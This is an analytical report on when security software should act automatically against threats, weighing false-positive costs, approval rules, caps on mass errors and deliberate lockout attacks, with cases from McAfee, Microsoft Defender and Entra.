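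Later work deals with changing conditions. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that runs on several copies of a server. The response software can restart any copy from a clean image, but must weigh the cost of restarting against the cost of leaving a compromised copy running. The normal number of alerts changes with traffic and software updates, so the response software revises its policy by simulating what could happen next, which takes seconds. The method outperformed earlier ones on CAGE-2, a widely used simulated network, and the researchers also tried it on a physical testbed. They assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defender.

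Other models leave out parts of the decision. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) looks for the sequence of actions that will recover a system fastest. It assumes the incident is real, so it doesn't account for the harm of responding to a false alarm. Hossain and Calboreanu's model updates the probability of an attack as log events arrive, but the defender can only contain the attack or stay passive, not ask a person.

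More information doesn't always make a response worthwhile. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) describes a system that is operating normally, under attack or already broken into. The defender can wait, defend or reset the system. The model assigns separate costs to each period under attack, each period in which a break-in persists, each defence and each reset. Even if the defender always knows the system's state, waiting during an attack can have a lower cost than defending.

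Suppose an attack begins in half of all normal periods and has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period it lasts. An attack costs 1 point per period, a defence costs 30 and works 90% of the time, and a reset costs 100 and always works. Kreidl's formulas give an average cost per period of 8.5 points for waiting until a break-in and then resetting, 11.0 for defending against every attack and 33.3 for resetting at every attack. Defending does worse than waiting here because a new attack soon replaces the one it stopped. If attacks begin in only one normal period in 1,000, defending costs about a third as much as waiting.

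The example also assumes that a reset repairs everything, but a reset can't undo data theft. Kreidl finds that if break-ins are catastrophic and resets sometimes fail, the defender should reset at the first sign of an attack. The example's result is therefore more relevant to a website under constant attack that a company can easily rebuild than to an employee's laptop. A journal rejected the paper in 2010 because reviewers found the model too simple to be of much practical use, and Kreidl describes the version released in 2025 as essentially unreviewed.

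Imperfect detectors make the best policy much more complicated. Booker and Musman, of the American research organisation MITRE, modelled a network of four machines, two of them valuable targets. The defender earns 10 points for each step in which both targets are safe and loses 800 if either is compromised. It also loses 30 points for resetting one of the other two machines and 50 for resetting the whole network, but none for doing nothing.

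In one version, 10% of the readings from uncompromised machines were false positives, and the attacker usually did nothing for long stretches. The best policy included a long chain of decisions in case repeated false positives were hiding a real compromise. Some versions needed policies with more than 100,000 separate decision points. In another example, an attacker used a stolen password to reach a server. Resetting the server removed the attacker, who could then come back with the same password. Disabling the account stopped the attack completely, so the software selected that response as long as it didn't cost too much.

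Booker and Musman chose the points somewhat arbitrarily, and their planner needs estimates of how often the sensors are wrong and how the attacker behaves. A company that can only guess at these has little reason to trust a policy with 100,000 decision points more than a few thresholds that its staff can check.

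## Rules used when costs cannot be measured

Setting even a few thresholds requires estimating the cost of each mistake and the probability that each alarm is real. Many companies have neither estimate, so they use simpler rules. Some automate only the actions that would do little harm if the alarm were false. Others let software act only when its detections are almost always right, or require a person to approve any disruptive action.

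### Benefit and regret

Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses into four cells by whether their benefit and regret are high or low. Benefit is high when the threat is confirmed and well understood, and regret is high when the response could disrupt the organisation's work.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
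| High benefit | Automate, as most organisations already do. Examples: removing malware, locking an account after repeated failed logins | Automate with oversight, as far as the organisation's attitude to risk allows. Examples: dealing with a compromised website the organisation depends on, installing patches |
| Low benefit | Automate next. Examples: blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organisation has ever tried to contact, removing adware | Don't automate. Investigate until the case fits another cell |

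The American research laboratory noticed that many organisations insist on approving their own automated responses but let an antivirus vendor take the same actions without knowing how the vendor decides. It advises them to ask when an action should be automatic rather than whether it should be.

Its least obvious advice is to automate low-regret actions against threats that nobody has confirmed. The threshold formula shows why this can work. Suppose a company blocks 10,000 suspect addresses that its staff have never contacted. Staff later need ten of them, and each costs $50 to unblock, so a mistaken block costs about five cents on average. If blocking a truly malicious address has a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a $100,000 compromise, it prevents an average loss of $100. The company should then block any address with at least a one in 2,000 chance of being malicious, so it doesn't need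 a good estimate of the probability. It can check its own logs to see whether anyone has used the address, which is much easier than establishing whether an attacker controls it.

Waiting for proof can also make a block useless. In a fuller account of the method, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory gives the example of a domain that an attacker uses to control infected machines. The attacker may have moved to another domain by the time a reputation service has rated the first one.

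But an action labeled "low benefit" and "low regret" can still lose money, because the labels don't show which is lower. If staff needed one in ten of the blocked addresses, a mistaken block would cost $5 and the threshold would rise to 4.8%. Blocking a list on which only 2% of addresses were malicious would then cost the company more than it saved, even though each block still looked harmless. Locking an account after failed logins is low-regret only if the employee can get back in quickly. The matrix gives no threshold for high-benefit, high-regret actions such as isolating an important server. The laboratory suggests relying on prevention in those cases, so that fewer such decisions arise.

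### From the matrix to a procedure

In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published several papers that turn the matrix into a procedure for indicators of compromise, which are addresses, domains and files that somebody has linked to an attack. Organisations receive long lists of these indicators, and many never use the lists because checking each entry takes too long.

*Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes a process in which software first discards entries that local rules mark as false positives or that existing security tools already block. The software then compares the rest with an allow list of addresses, domains and files that the organisation is known to use. A match is high-regret, so it goes to an analyst.

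The next step is enrichment, which means looking up more information about each entry. Frick first checks whether any person or program in the organisation has ever used the address, website or file, because this check is the most useful and takes the fewest resources. If none has, the software blocks it. In earlier pilots, up to 99% of the entries that weren't false positives had never been used in the organisation. Only the remaining entries need searches of reputation services, which can use up bandwidth and paid licences. Analysts decide the cases that are still unclear, and review the automatic blocks as a group instead of approving each one. Frick also recommends making every block easy for staff to undo.

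The web address in the worked example would fail the first enrichment test, because the employee's laptop has already contacted it, but it might pass a later one. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory treats any domain registered less than 30 days ago as low-regret, since an organisation is unlikely to depend on something so new, and an old in-house tool would rarely need it. For most numerical internet addresses, the laboratory requires both an entry on a block list and a history of no more than two domains at that address, because blocking an address that hosts many websites could cut off legitimate ones.

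With such tests, software in several pilots rated about a third of all incoming threat information as low-regret within seconds. Frick's 99% is far higher, but it is the best result for entries that remained after filtering and that one organisation could compare with its own history. The pilots applied general tests to everything that arrived.

The method isn't entirely consistent about what regret means. By definition, a low-regret action is unlikely to disrupt work whether or not the threat is real. Yet Frick's *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (2021) also gives the label to any indicator that trusted analysts consider malicious. A high probability of an attack is a good reason to act, but it doesn't make a mistaken block less disruptive. A company that uses one label for both can't tell from the label which blocks would be harmless if the analysts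 were wrong.

Past use is also an imperfect guide to future need. An employee may need to order from a new supplier whose website is less than 30 days old and absent from the company's logs. Letting blocks expire limits the harm of blocking such a site. Watson's *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense* (2021) suggests doing this because attackers change their addresses often and security vendors usually take over the blocking once a threat is widely known.

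*Enabling Automation in Security Operations* (Watson, 2021) gives quarantining a compromised device and resetting an administrator's credentials as examples of responses that an analyst should approve. The software prepares a ticket with the evidence, a preapproved recommendation and the code to carry it out. Over time, the organisation may find conditions in which it can skip the approval.

### What the pilots measured

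The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory used a CISA grant to test the approach for a year on live government systems in Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts and Texas. Arizona's Maricopa County and a national centre that shares threat information among state and local governments also took part. According to the laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*, the time needed to defend against a reported threat fell from about three days to less than three minutes. One state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day it first appeared. The laboratory also reports that earlier work with critical industries cut response times from 11 hours to 10 minutes (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2020).

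These results support the claim that automation is faster than manual review. They provide much less evidence about regret, because the laboratory did not report how many legitimate connections were blocked by mistake. It also did not compare the states with similar ones that lacked the feed. The 270,000 attacks are weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from one source and a single correct block could have stopped them all.

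The papers are not current federal policy. Each has a disclaimer that its views are the author's, and CISA has archived at least one of them, *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*, with a notice that archived material may be outdated.

### Microsoft's 99% rule

Microsoft has to choose a rule for customers whose costs it mostly can't see. Defender's automatic attack disruption, which contains attacks in progress, can disable accounts and cut off devices without approval. Microsoft requires these actions to be at least 99% precise, measured on real customer data after a trial period in which new detectors cannot act. It combines machine-learning results, evidence from its other products and expert review to decide which past alarms were real, so the precision figure depends on Microsoft's own judgement of its mistakes.

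Other safeguards reduce the harm from a mistake. Automatic isolation, which Microsoft began previewing in May 2026, applies only to workstations. It ends after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Customers can also keep chosen programs and network destinations available on an isolated machine, or exempt the machine from automatic isolation, according to IT-Administrator's *Preview*.

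A 99% threshold for each case would be right only if a mistake cost 99 times the loss averted by a correct response. In the worked example, moving from quarantine to isolation averts $25,000 when the attack is real, so a mistaken isolation would have to cost an extra $2.475 million instead of $1,800. At a 90% probability of attack, quarantining the file without isolating the laptop would cost the company an average of $22,320 more than isolating it. Time limits and quick release lower the calculated threshold, which puts it even further below 99%.

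Not knowing customers' costs doesn't by itself justify such a high threshold. Suppose a mistaken isolation costs 99 customers $1,800 each and costs one customer $200,000. The average is $3,782, and a vendor that couldn't tell these customers apart would minimise their total losses with a threshold of 13%. But if one mistaken isolation in 20 also led a customer to turn off a feature worth $200,000 to it over the following years, the average cost of a mistake would rise by $10,000 and the threshold would rise to 36%. A vendor may also want a higher threshold to allow for errors in its probabilities, and because one faulty detector can affect many customers at once.

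The 99% figure makes more sense as a promise about the feature's average performance. If 99 of a customer's 100 isolations stop real attacks, the customer gains overall unless a mistake costs more than 99 times what a correct isolation saves, so Microsoft can offer the feature to customers with very different costs and expect nearly all of them to benefit. At 90% precision, a customer would still gain if a mistake cost less than nine times the saving. That includes the critical server in the earlier example, where the ratio was eight. The 99% standard protects customers whose ratio is above nine, but it may leave more attacks running for all the others.

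This promise also depends on each customer getting roughly the average precision. Suppose Defender isolates 10,000 machines across all its customers and is wrong about 100 of them. If 20 of those mistakes happen at one company with an unusual in-house tool, and that company also had five real attacks, its precision is only 20%. Automatic isolation still saves the company money if each mistake costs $1,800, but not if each costs more than $6,250.

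Microsoft has some information about costs because it classifies machines by importance and role. It argues that critical systems produce fewer harmless events, so a detection there is more likely to be real. Even if that is true, it doesn't reduce the cost of a false positive. Restricting automatic isolation to workstations addresses cost more directly, because it excludes most machines that many people depend on.

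### When a person has to approve

Two research designs from 2026 leave disruptive actions to a person. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe a system in which a language model suggests what an attacker may be doing and other software checks whether the network would allow it. The system then scores each possible response:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

Containment and impact both range from 0 to 1. In the only worked example, an attacker has apparently stolen a finance employee's password. Isolating the workstation scores 0.599, disabling the account 0.498 and monitoring 0.105. Plans with a high expected impact go to an analyst, while others may run automatically.

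The score leaves out the probability of an attack. The language model was 74% confident that someone was misusing the password, but isolation would have scored the same if the model had been 7.4% confident. If containment helps only in a real attack and the business impact matters only in a false alarm, then by these figures isolation beats monitoring when the probability of an attack is above about 7.7%. This threshold is close to the worked example's 6.7% only by coincidence, because the impact scores are simplified estimates. Roy and Singh tested the system on an invented network of 50 machines and users without carrying out any of the responses, so they have no evidence on whether the approval rule prevents costly mistakes.

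*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) sorts actions by whether staff can reverse them. Software may gather information freely. It may take reversible actions, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second program has checked the evidence. An analyst must approve irreversible actions, and each proposal comes with a script for undoing it.

The paper counts disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although Microsoft automates the same action partly because staff can undo it. Both descriptions are defensible, since an analyst can restore the connection but not the lost hours. A company that used reversibility as its rule would have to decide whether lost time makes an action irreversible. The paper is also inconsistent about how much software may do alone, because elsewhere it requires a person to approve every change to the network.

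Vallabhaneni and colleagues list a penalty for disrupting business among the safeguards, but the training reward they describe is 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a false alarm counts the same as a missed attack. On eight days of records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the simulated attacks. They report a median of 6.3 seconds for the full cycle, including human approval, but their breakdown ends when the recommendation is ready and includes no time for the analyst to read it.

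### What the simpler rules cost

That missing time is the main difference between an approval rule and the calculated thresholds. The table below gives the average further cost after the software quarantines the file on the employee's laptop, using the earlier prices and a half-hour review.

| Probability of attack | Isolate, then check | Ask first | Quarantine only |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $184 | $85 | $250 |
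| 10% | $170 | $535 | $2,500 |
| 50% | $110 | $2,535 | $12,500 |
| 90% | $50 | $4,535 | $22,500 |

At a 1% probability, asking first is cheapest, so a company that requires approval loses nothing. Above the 2.9% threshold calculated earlier, isolating first costs less. Watson's prepared tickets reduce the loss by speeding up the decision. If an analyst could decide equally well in five minutes, asking first at a 50% probability would cost about $400 more than isolating first, instead of about $2,400 more. The 2.9% threshold wouldn't change, because a faster decision shortens a mistaken isolation and the attacker's extra time equally.

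A 99% rule applied to each case costs the same as asking first while analysts are on duty, provided they read the alert promptly. At night, the costs in the last column apply. At a 50% probability, isolating the laptop until morning would cost at most $900 on average, even with nobody to release it, compared with $12,500 for leaving it connected. The rule therefore costs the most for companies with the fewest analysts, which also have the most to gain from automation.

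The simpler rules and the calculation mostly agree on actions that are inexpensive to get wrong. The calculated threshold for quarantining the file is only 0.7%, and both the benefit and regret matrix and SENTINEL-RL's tiers would usually let software do it. For isolating the critical server, the calculated threshold is 88.9%. Few alarms are that certain, so requiring a person makes little difference most of the time. The rules and the calculation differ most on actions like isolating a laptop, where a mistake is a nuisance but a delay can be very expensive.

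### Leaving it on or tuning it first

Microsoft advises customers to exempt particular users, devices or addresses from attack disruption rather than turn it off. It argued in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) that opting out materially increases risk because an attacker can do serious damage in a few extra minutes. Turning the whole feature off requires a support request, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*.

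Exemptions reflect costs only roughly. A customer can't set Defender to isolate ordinary laptops at 20% confidence and the payroll clerk's at 60%. According to Microsoft, Defender's intermediate settings require approval for some file repairs but still let attack disruption act without it. Excluding a group of devices also affects automatic investigation and repair on them, so a company that only wants to prevent a disruptive isolation may lose useful, less disruptive actions too.

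Critics want customers to do more work before relying on features such as automatic isolation. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that automatic isolation is most important for understaffed teams but needs careful tuning. Otherwise, attackers can use it to disrupt administrators' accounts. Enriquez (2026) did this in a test network, as described in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*.

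Enriquez also describes an incident from 2025 in which the software was right but still caused confusion. An employee had entered a password on a fake website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise Defender had imposed the restrictions, so they thought the attack had spread and called in the security leadership. Telling the analysts what the software was allowed to do might have prevented this, but better probabilities would not have.

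Government guidance also favours preparation within each organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), which CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation* presents as a joint publication, covers software that collects security records and runs prewritten responses. It warns that badly configured software can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt services. It recommends involving security staff, developers who know the organisation's own programs, and lawyers who know its obligations, and says automated response software is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

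That advice is hard to apply to Defender, because the organisations least able to tune it often have nobody to respond at night. The Australian guidance mainly concerns responses a company designs itself, where an inexperienced team can write a bad rule. Microsoft writes and tests its own detectors, so a small company takes on less of that risk by leaving them on. The company still has to tell Microsoft which machines and accounts it can't do without, but it can list these without estimating the cost of every mistake.

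## Limiting one error that hits many machines or accounts

A list of critical machines gives little protection when one bad detection hits all the others. Thresholds for individual laptops have the same weakness. If software applies the 6.7% isolation threshold to 10,000 laptops based on one detection rule, a single error can make all 10,000 decisions wrong at once.

### Why separate decisions go wrong together

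Suppose a new rule flags a file that is on all 10,000 of a company's laptops, and the software estimates a 10% chance that each laptop is compromised. If the cases are independent, about 1,000 laptops are compromised and 9,000 are not. If the rule is instead either right about every laptop or wrong about all of them, there is a 10% chance that all 10,000 are compromised and a 90% chance that none are. Isolating every laptop would produce an average of 9,000 mistaken isolations in both situations, so it would do the same average harm if the total were just the sum of the harm to each laptop's user.

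But when errors share a cause, one half-hour review can settle all 10,000 cases, whereas an analyst would have to check independent errors one laptop at a time. Software that decides case by case will have isolated every laptop before the analyst finishes that review.

The 10% is also less reliable than usual, because the company calibrated the score on ordinary days. At the false-positive rate calculated earlier for isolation, the company would expect about 13 false alarms and one real one a day. If alarms were independent, 50 in an hour would practically never happen. A burst that large almost certainly has a common cause, which could be an outbreak or a faulty rule, and the scores of individual laptops don't show which.

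Costs can also grow faster than the number of machines. Suppose each broken laptop takes a technician half an hour to repair, and the company has 20 technicians. They can repair 100 laptops in two and a half hours, so employees wait an hour and a quarter on average. Repairing 10,000 laptops takes 250 working hours, and the average wait is 125 hours. With a hundred times as many laptops, the cost of lost time at $100 an hour grows ten-thousandfold, from $12,500 to $125 million. Keeping 100 spare laptops would be enough for the smaller outage but would barely reduce the cost of the larger one. The error may also break the technicians' own laptops, which would slow repairs.

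### Mass errors on record

The half-hour repair comes from a real case on 21 April 2010, when the antivirus company McAfee released an update that mistook svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run its own services, for a virus. The software quarantined the file on computers running one version of Windows XP, and many of them restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Svensson's *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs* reported that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries.

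McAfee said the error affected less than half of 1% of its business customers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, but it could affect thousands of computers at a single customer. The Independent cited local reports that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school were affected. The head of a firm helping with repairs said one multinational had 50,000 computers stuck restarting, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. At his estimate of 30 minutes per computer, repairs at that company would take 25,000 hours of work.

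McAfee said a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty update through. In a statement that Krebs on Security (2010) published that day, the company said it had removed the update from its servers for corporate customers. It also posted a replacement, but computers stuck in the restart cycle couldn't receive it, so technicians had to go from desk to desk. McAfee offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs, though apparently not wider losses such as cancelled work. RTTNews reports that the incident reduced McAfee's quarterly revenue by $6.12 million, but that figure doesn't measure what customers lost.

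In a similar case on 13 January 2023, a faulty Microsoft Defender detection update deleted shortcuts from Start menus, taskbars and desktops. The rule involved was meant to stop Office macros, small programs inside documents, from calling certain Windows functions. Woodgate (2023) says in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the error affected only customers who had set the rule to block. Switching it to audit mode, which only logs, prevented further deletions.

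Microsoft's incident notice, which AppRiver (2023) reposted, doesn't state how many computers were affected. It lists the start time as 08:51 UTC and the time of the corrected update as 18:03, about nine hours later. That update stopped the deletions but didn't restore any shortcuts. Microsoft wrote a script that recreated many of them, and the notice lists the incident as ending almost six days after it started. The programs were still installed, so each employee probably lost far less than McAfee's customers had.

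In April 2025 Microsoft Entra, the company's sign-in service, issued false alerts that some users' passwords might have leaked. Microsoft had found that it was wrongly recording some refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without a new password check, and cancelling them as a precaution triggered the alerts. Some organisations' accounts were then locked. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) gives a first-hand account of one lockout, which ended when the user reset his password himself.

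Microsoft's support notice doesn't give the number of accounts, and its date of 20 April for the alerts is doubtful because the writer's own records show the action against his account on the 19th. An administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported about half a dozen blocked accounts, with no risky sign-ins or other signs of attack. Alerts about leaked passwords are normally good evidence, but Microsoft's own repair had produced these.

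CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 was larger, but a faulty update caused it, not a false positive, so a higher threshold would not have prevented it. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the security company's update was available for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices.

Attackers can also exploit mass errors. The Register (2010) reported that criminals manipulated search results so that people looking for help with the McAfee problem found links to fake security software. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes attackers using a November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365 as a pretext for phishing emails.

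### A cap on reach

An action's reach is the number of computers, accounts or people it affects. A company can cap that number by making the software stop after a set number of actions until a person allows more.

If a faulty rule would isolate 10,000 laptops at a cost of $2,000 each, a cap of 50 laptops would reduce the company's loss from $20 million to $100,000. The cap has to cover quarantine too, as the McAfee case shows. If the software stopped isolating laptops after the first 50 but still quarantined the file on the other 9,950, at $200 each, the total loss would be about $2.1 million.

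In a real outbreak, compromised laptops beyond the first 50 stay connected until someone lifts the cap. If 1,000 of them wait half an hour, and an attacker does $10,000 of damage an hour on each, the cap adds $5 million to the loss. Let q be the share of such bursts that are false. The cap pays when

q × $19.9 million > (1 − q) × $5 million

which means when q is above 5 / 24.9, or about 20%. Put the other way round, the software should go beyond 50 laptops without asking only if the burst as a whole is at least 80% likely to be a real outbreak.

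The 20% depends heavily on how the company recovers. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Saved in a false burst | Added loss in an outbreak | Cap pays if false bursts exceed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original figures | $19.9m | $5m | 20% |
| Each laptop holds up only its own user | $9.9m | $5m | 34% |
| Technicians repair every laptop by hand | $125m | $5m | 4% |
| One command releases every laptop after half an hour | $3.5m | $5m | 59% |
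| Nobody is on duty to lift the cap | $19.9m | $50m | 72% |

The second row corrects the original figure, which was too high. A mistaken isolation holds up three people, but 10,000 isolations can't hold up 30,000 people in a company of 10,000. The last row assumes that the 1,000 compromised laptops get only a notification, which costs $50,000 more per attack than isolation. A company with no night staff should therefore pay someone to be on call, or set a higher cap at night.

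The original cap can do more good than harm even if most bursts are real. Microsoft's products have had several mass errors in recent years. Besides the deleted shortcuts and the Entra lockouts, Defender sent false ransomware alerts for about two hours in March 2022, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers*. In September 2026 it flagged links to Google's search engine, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Most customers would not have suffered from every error, and some errors produced only alerts. But if two such errors had triggered mass isolation at one company, the cap would still have done more good than harm unless the company also had more than eight real outbreaks large enough to reach it, an extraordinary number for most companies.

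Large failures that people first suspect are attacks often have other causes. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that a series of outages in November 2026 hit Microsoft 365, airlines and a bank, and that every affected organisation said the cause wasn't a hack. This is only indirect evidence about q, because an outage is different from a burst of security alarms.

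The company also has to decide whether to set one cap for all isolations or a separate cap for each rule. With a single cap, a faulty rule could use up all 50 isolations and leave a laptop with an unrelated, genuine infection connected. Separate caps avoid this, but if the same fault affects ten rules, the software can isolate 500 laptops. A small cap for each rule and a larger one for the whole company limit both problems.

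### Slowing down instead of stopping

A rate limit allows a certain number of actions in each period, so the software can keep acting even if nobody responds. Suppose an attacker has compromised 200 laptops. With a limit of 50 isolations an hour, the software isolates 50 immediately and the other 150 over the next three hours. At $10,000 an hour for each waiting laptop, the delay costs $3 million. A cap of 50 would cost $750,000 if an analyst lifted it after half an hour, but $7.5 million if nobody lifted it.

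The cap works better when the alarms are false. Over a ten-hour night, the rate limit would let a faulty rule isolate 500 laptops, at a cost of $1 million, while the cap would hold the loss to $100,000. A rate limit is therefore most useful when real outbreaks are the greater worry and nobody is available to approve more actions. With either limit, the software should act first on the machines where isolation is likely to save the most.

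### Releasing new detections in stages

A company can also catch a faulty rule before it reaches most machines by sending each update to a small pilot group first, then to larger groups in turn. A reader described this method in a comment on the SANS Internet Storm Center's page about the McAfee incident. If the pilot has 100 laptops, a rule that wrongly isolates all of them costs $200,000 instead of $20 million.

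Staging delays new protection for the other 9,900 laptops. Suppose the company receives one update a day and holds it back from them for two hours. If the company has one compromise a day and a tenth of compromises can be caught only with the newest update, about one every 120 days will fall in that gap. Even if the software missed that compromise completely, at an extra cost of $90,000, the delay would cost an average of $750 a day, or about $274,000 a year. Staging would be worth it if the company expected a faulty rule of this kind more than once in 72 years.

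The same delay costs much more during a fast outbreak. If 100 laptops are already compromised, and each costs $10,000 an hour, a two-hour delay costs $2 million. This justifies an emergency route for urgent rules, but those rules also get the least testing. In 2026 Microsoft hurried out a Defender rule after criminals obtained code-signing certificates, which verify who made a program, from DigiCert. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the rule was too broad and removed legitimate certificates from some Windows computers. Some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems. Even an urgent rule could run on a few hundred machines for ten minutes before going to the rest.

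A pilot catches a fault only if it includes the kinds of machine the fault affects. McAfee's error affected Windows XP computers with a particular service pack, so a pilot group without any would have missed it. Customers may also be unable to delay an update. After the 2023 deletions, a customer commenting on Microsoft's site complained that Defender offered few options for staging detection updates. CrowdStrike added more deployment stages after its outage, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

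### Keeping a way back in

If one false positive disables every administrator's account, nobody can sign in to reverse it. A company can prevent this by keeping an emergency account that automated responses can't disable. Whoever uses that account also needs a way to sign in that doesn't rely on the service that may have failed, and a computer that the security software won't isolate.

If an attacker steals an exempt emergency account, the software can't suspend it. Suppose a company-wide lockout costs $1 million an hour, and the emergency account would shorten it from eight hours to one, saving $7 million. If a thief with the account could do $10 million more damage than if the software could suspend it, the exemption is worthwhile unless such a theft is more than 70% as likely as a lockout. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the password offline and alerting a person whenever anyone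 uses the account. It should have only a few such accounts, since each one gives an attacker another target.

Automatic release can undo a mass error once someone has found the cause. Hanspal (2026) says in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that the corrected update should automatically restore the certificates Defender removed in 2026. A company could likewise release every laptop it isolated solely because of a withdrawn rule, and keep any laptop with other signs of attack isolated.

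Releasing 10,000 laptops an hour sooner saves $1 million if the alarm was false, but could cost $25 million if it was real and 1,000 of them are compromised. When another hour of investigation would settle the question, the company should release them immediately only if it is at least 96% sure the alarm was false. A timer that releases every isolated laptop after eight hours doesn't account for this difference in cost. It would be safer to suspend the timer during a burst, then release 50 laptops and watch them before releasing the rest.

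The release system can also fail during a wider outage. Jain's *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* reports that administrators could have trouble releasing quarantined messages during Microsoft's November 2026 outage. A company that counts on releasing 10,000 laptops with one command should therefore consider how many its technicians could reconnect by hand when it sets its cap.

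## Attackers who trigger the response on purpose

An attacker who deliberately causes false alarms can choose whose account the software disables and when, and can repeat the attack if it works. A faulty update, by contrast, affects whichever machines match it. A company facing such an attacker can no longer assume that the false-positive rate it measured on ordinary days will hold.

### Failed logins that lock out the real user

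Windows can lock an account after a set number of failed logins, which slows down anyone guessing the password. It also lets anyone who knows a username lock its owner out. Margosis (2014) points out in *Configuring Account Lockout* that whether the limit is 5 or 50 makes no difference to an attacker who wants to lock accounts, because a program can quickly fail 50 logins on each of many accounts.

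The limit on failed logins does affect password guessing and accidental lockouts. Microsoft's recommended settings for Windows 7 allowed 50 failures per 15 minutes, or 200 guesses an hour. For Windows 8, Microsoft cut the limit to 5. Its support engineers then saw many accidental lockouts, particularly as employees used more devices, so Microsoft settled on 10. These changes balanced password guessing against accidental lockouts, but left deliberate lockouts as easy as before.

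The duration of a lockout matters more. Suppose an attacker locks 10,000 accounts and then stops. If the locks expire after 15 minutes and each hour a person is locked out costs $100, the company loses $250,000. If administrators had to unlock every account by hand at five minutes each, the work would take 833 hours. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7*, which covers a US government security control, says automatic lockouts are usually temporary because such attacks are possible. But Margosis notes that an attacker who keeps going can lock each account again as soon as it reopens.

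The Johns Hopkins matrix of benefit and regret lists locking an account after failed logins as a low-regret action. That rating is reasonable when one employee forgets a password, but the same rule applied to a whole company can make its systems unusable. MITRE's *Account Use Policies* (2019) warns of this when lockout policies are too strict.

A better design can block the attacker without locking out the employee. Microsoft Entra counts failed logins from places where the user normally signs in separately from those in unfamiliar places. An attacker elsewhere can trigger a lockout for unfamiliar places while the employee can still sign in at the office. According to Microsoft, the first lockout lasts only a minute, entering the same wrong password repeatedly doesn't trigger one, and a locked-out user can get back in by resetting the password. Microsoft doesn't guarantee that real users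 will never be locked out. A travelling employee, for example, shares the unfamiliar count with the attacker.

Margosis recommends turning lockout off if employees sign in with smart cards and their accounts have no usable password. Attackers then have no password to guess, so a lockout prevents no loss and the threshold formula gives 100%.

### A test that disabled every account

Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, tested whether an attacker could use Defender's automatic attack disruption to lock a company out of its own systems. On a test network with 18 user accounts, Enriquez simulated an intruder working through several accounts until the evidence was strong enough to trigger Defender's response. According to CSO Online, Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's. This made the domain inaccessible, which is the part of a Windows network that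 manages accounts and sign-ins.

The test shows that this outcome is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is in a company with 10,000 accounts. An attacker would also need considerable access to imitate an intrusion across several accounts, and someone with that access could often do worse things than lock people out. A lockout can still help the attacker do those things, because disrupting administrators' accounts, the risk that Ullrich of the SANS Institute raised, delays the response.

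Enriquez triggered account disablement in the test, although CSO Online presents the test as a warning about Defender's new automatic isolation of devices. Microsoft limits automatic isolation to the affected workstation, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could cut off every computer in the same way.

Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper and repeated its advice to leave the feature on. A customer can reverse the automated responses only if an administrator can still sign in.

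Enriquez argues that software like Defender acts when the evidence reaches a threshold, without consistently accounting for how its actions affect the whole system. The paper recommends system-wide limits and safeguards that account for each user's privileges. A cap of three automatic disablements would have left 15 of the 18 accounts working, but the administrator's account could have been one of the three disabled, so the company would also need to protect that account.

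### Choosing the most expensive mistake

Alarms that attackers trigger on purpose barely change the decision to isolate an ordinary laptop. With the costs in the worked example, isolation is still better than quarantine even if attackers faked 14 of every 15 high-scoring alarms and only one came from a compromised laptop. Fake alarms have more effect on the decision to disable an account, because a mistake costs more and a correct action adds less benefit. Disabling the account stops being better than isolation when more than 43% of the alarms are fake.

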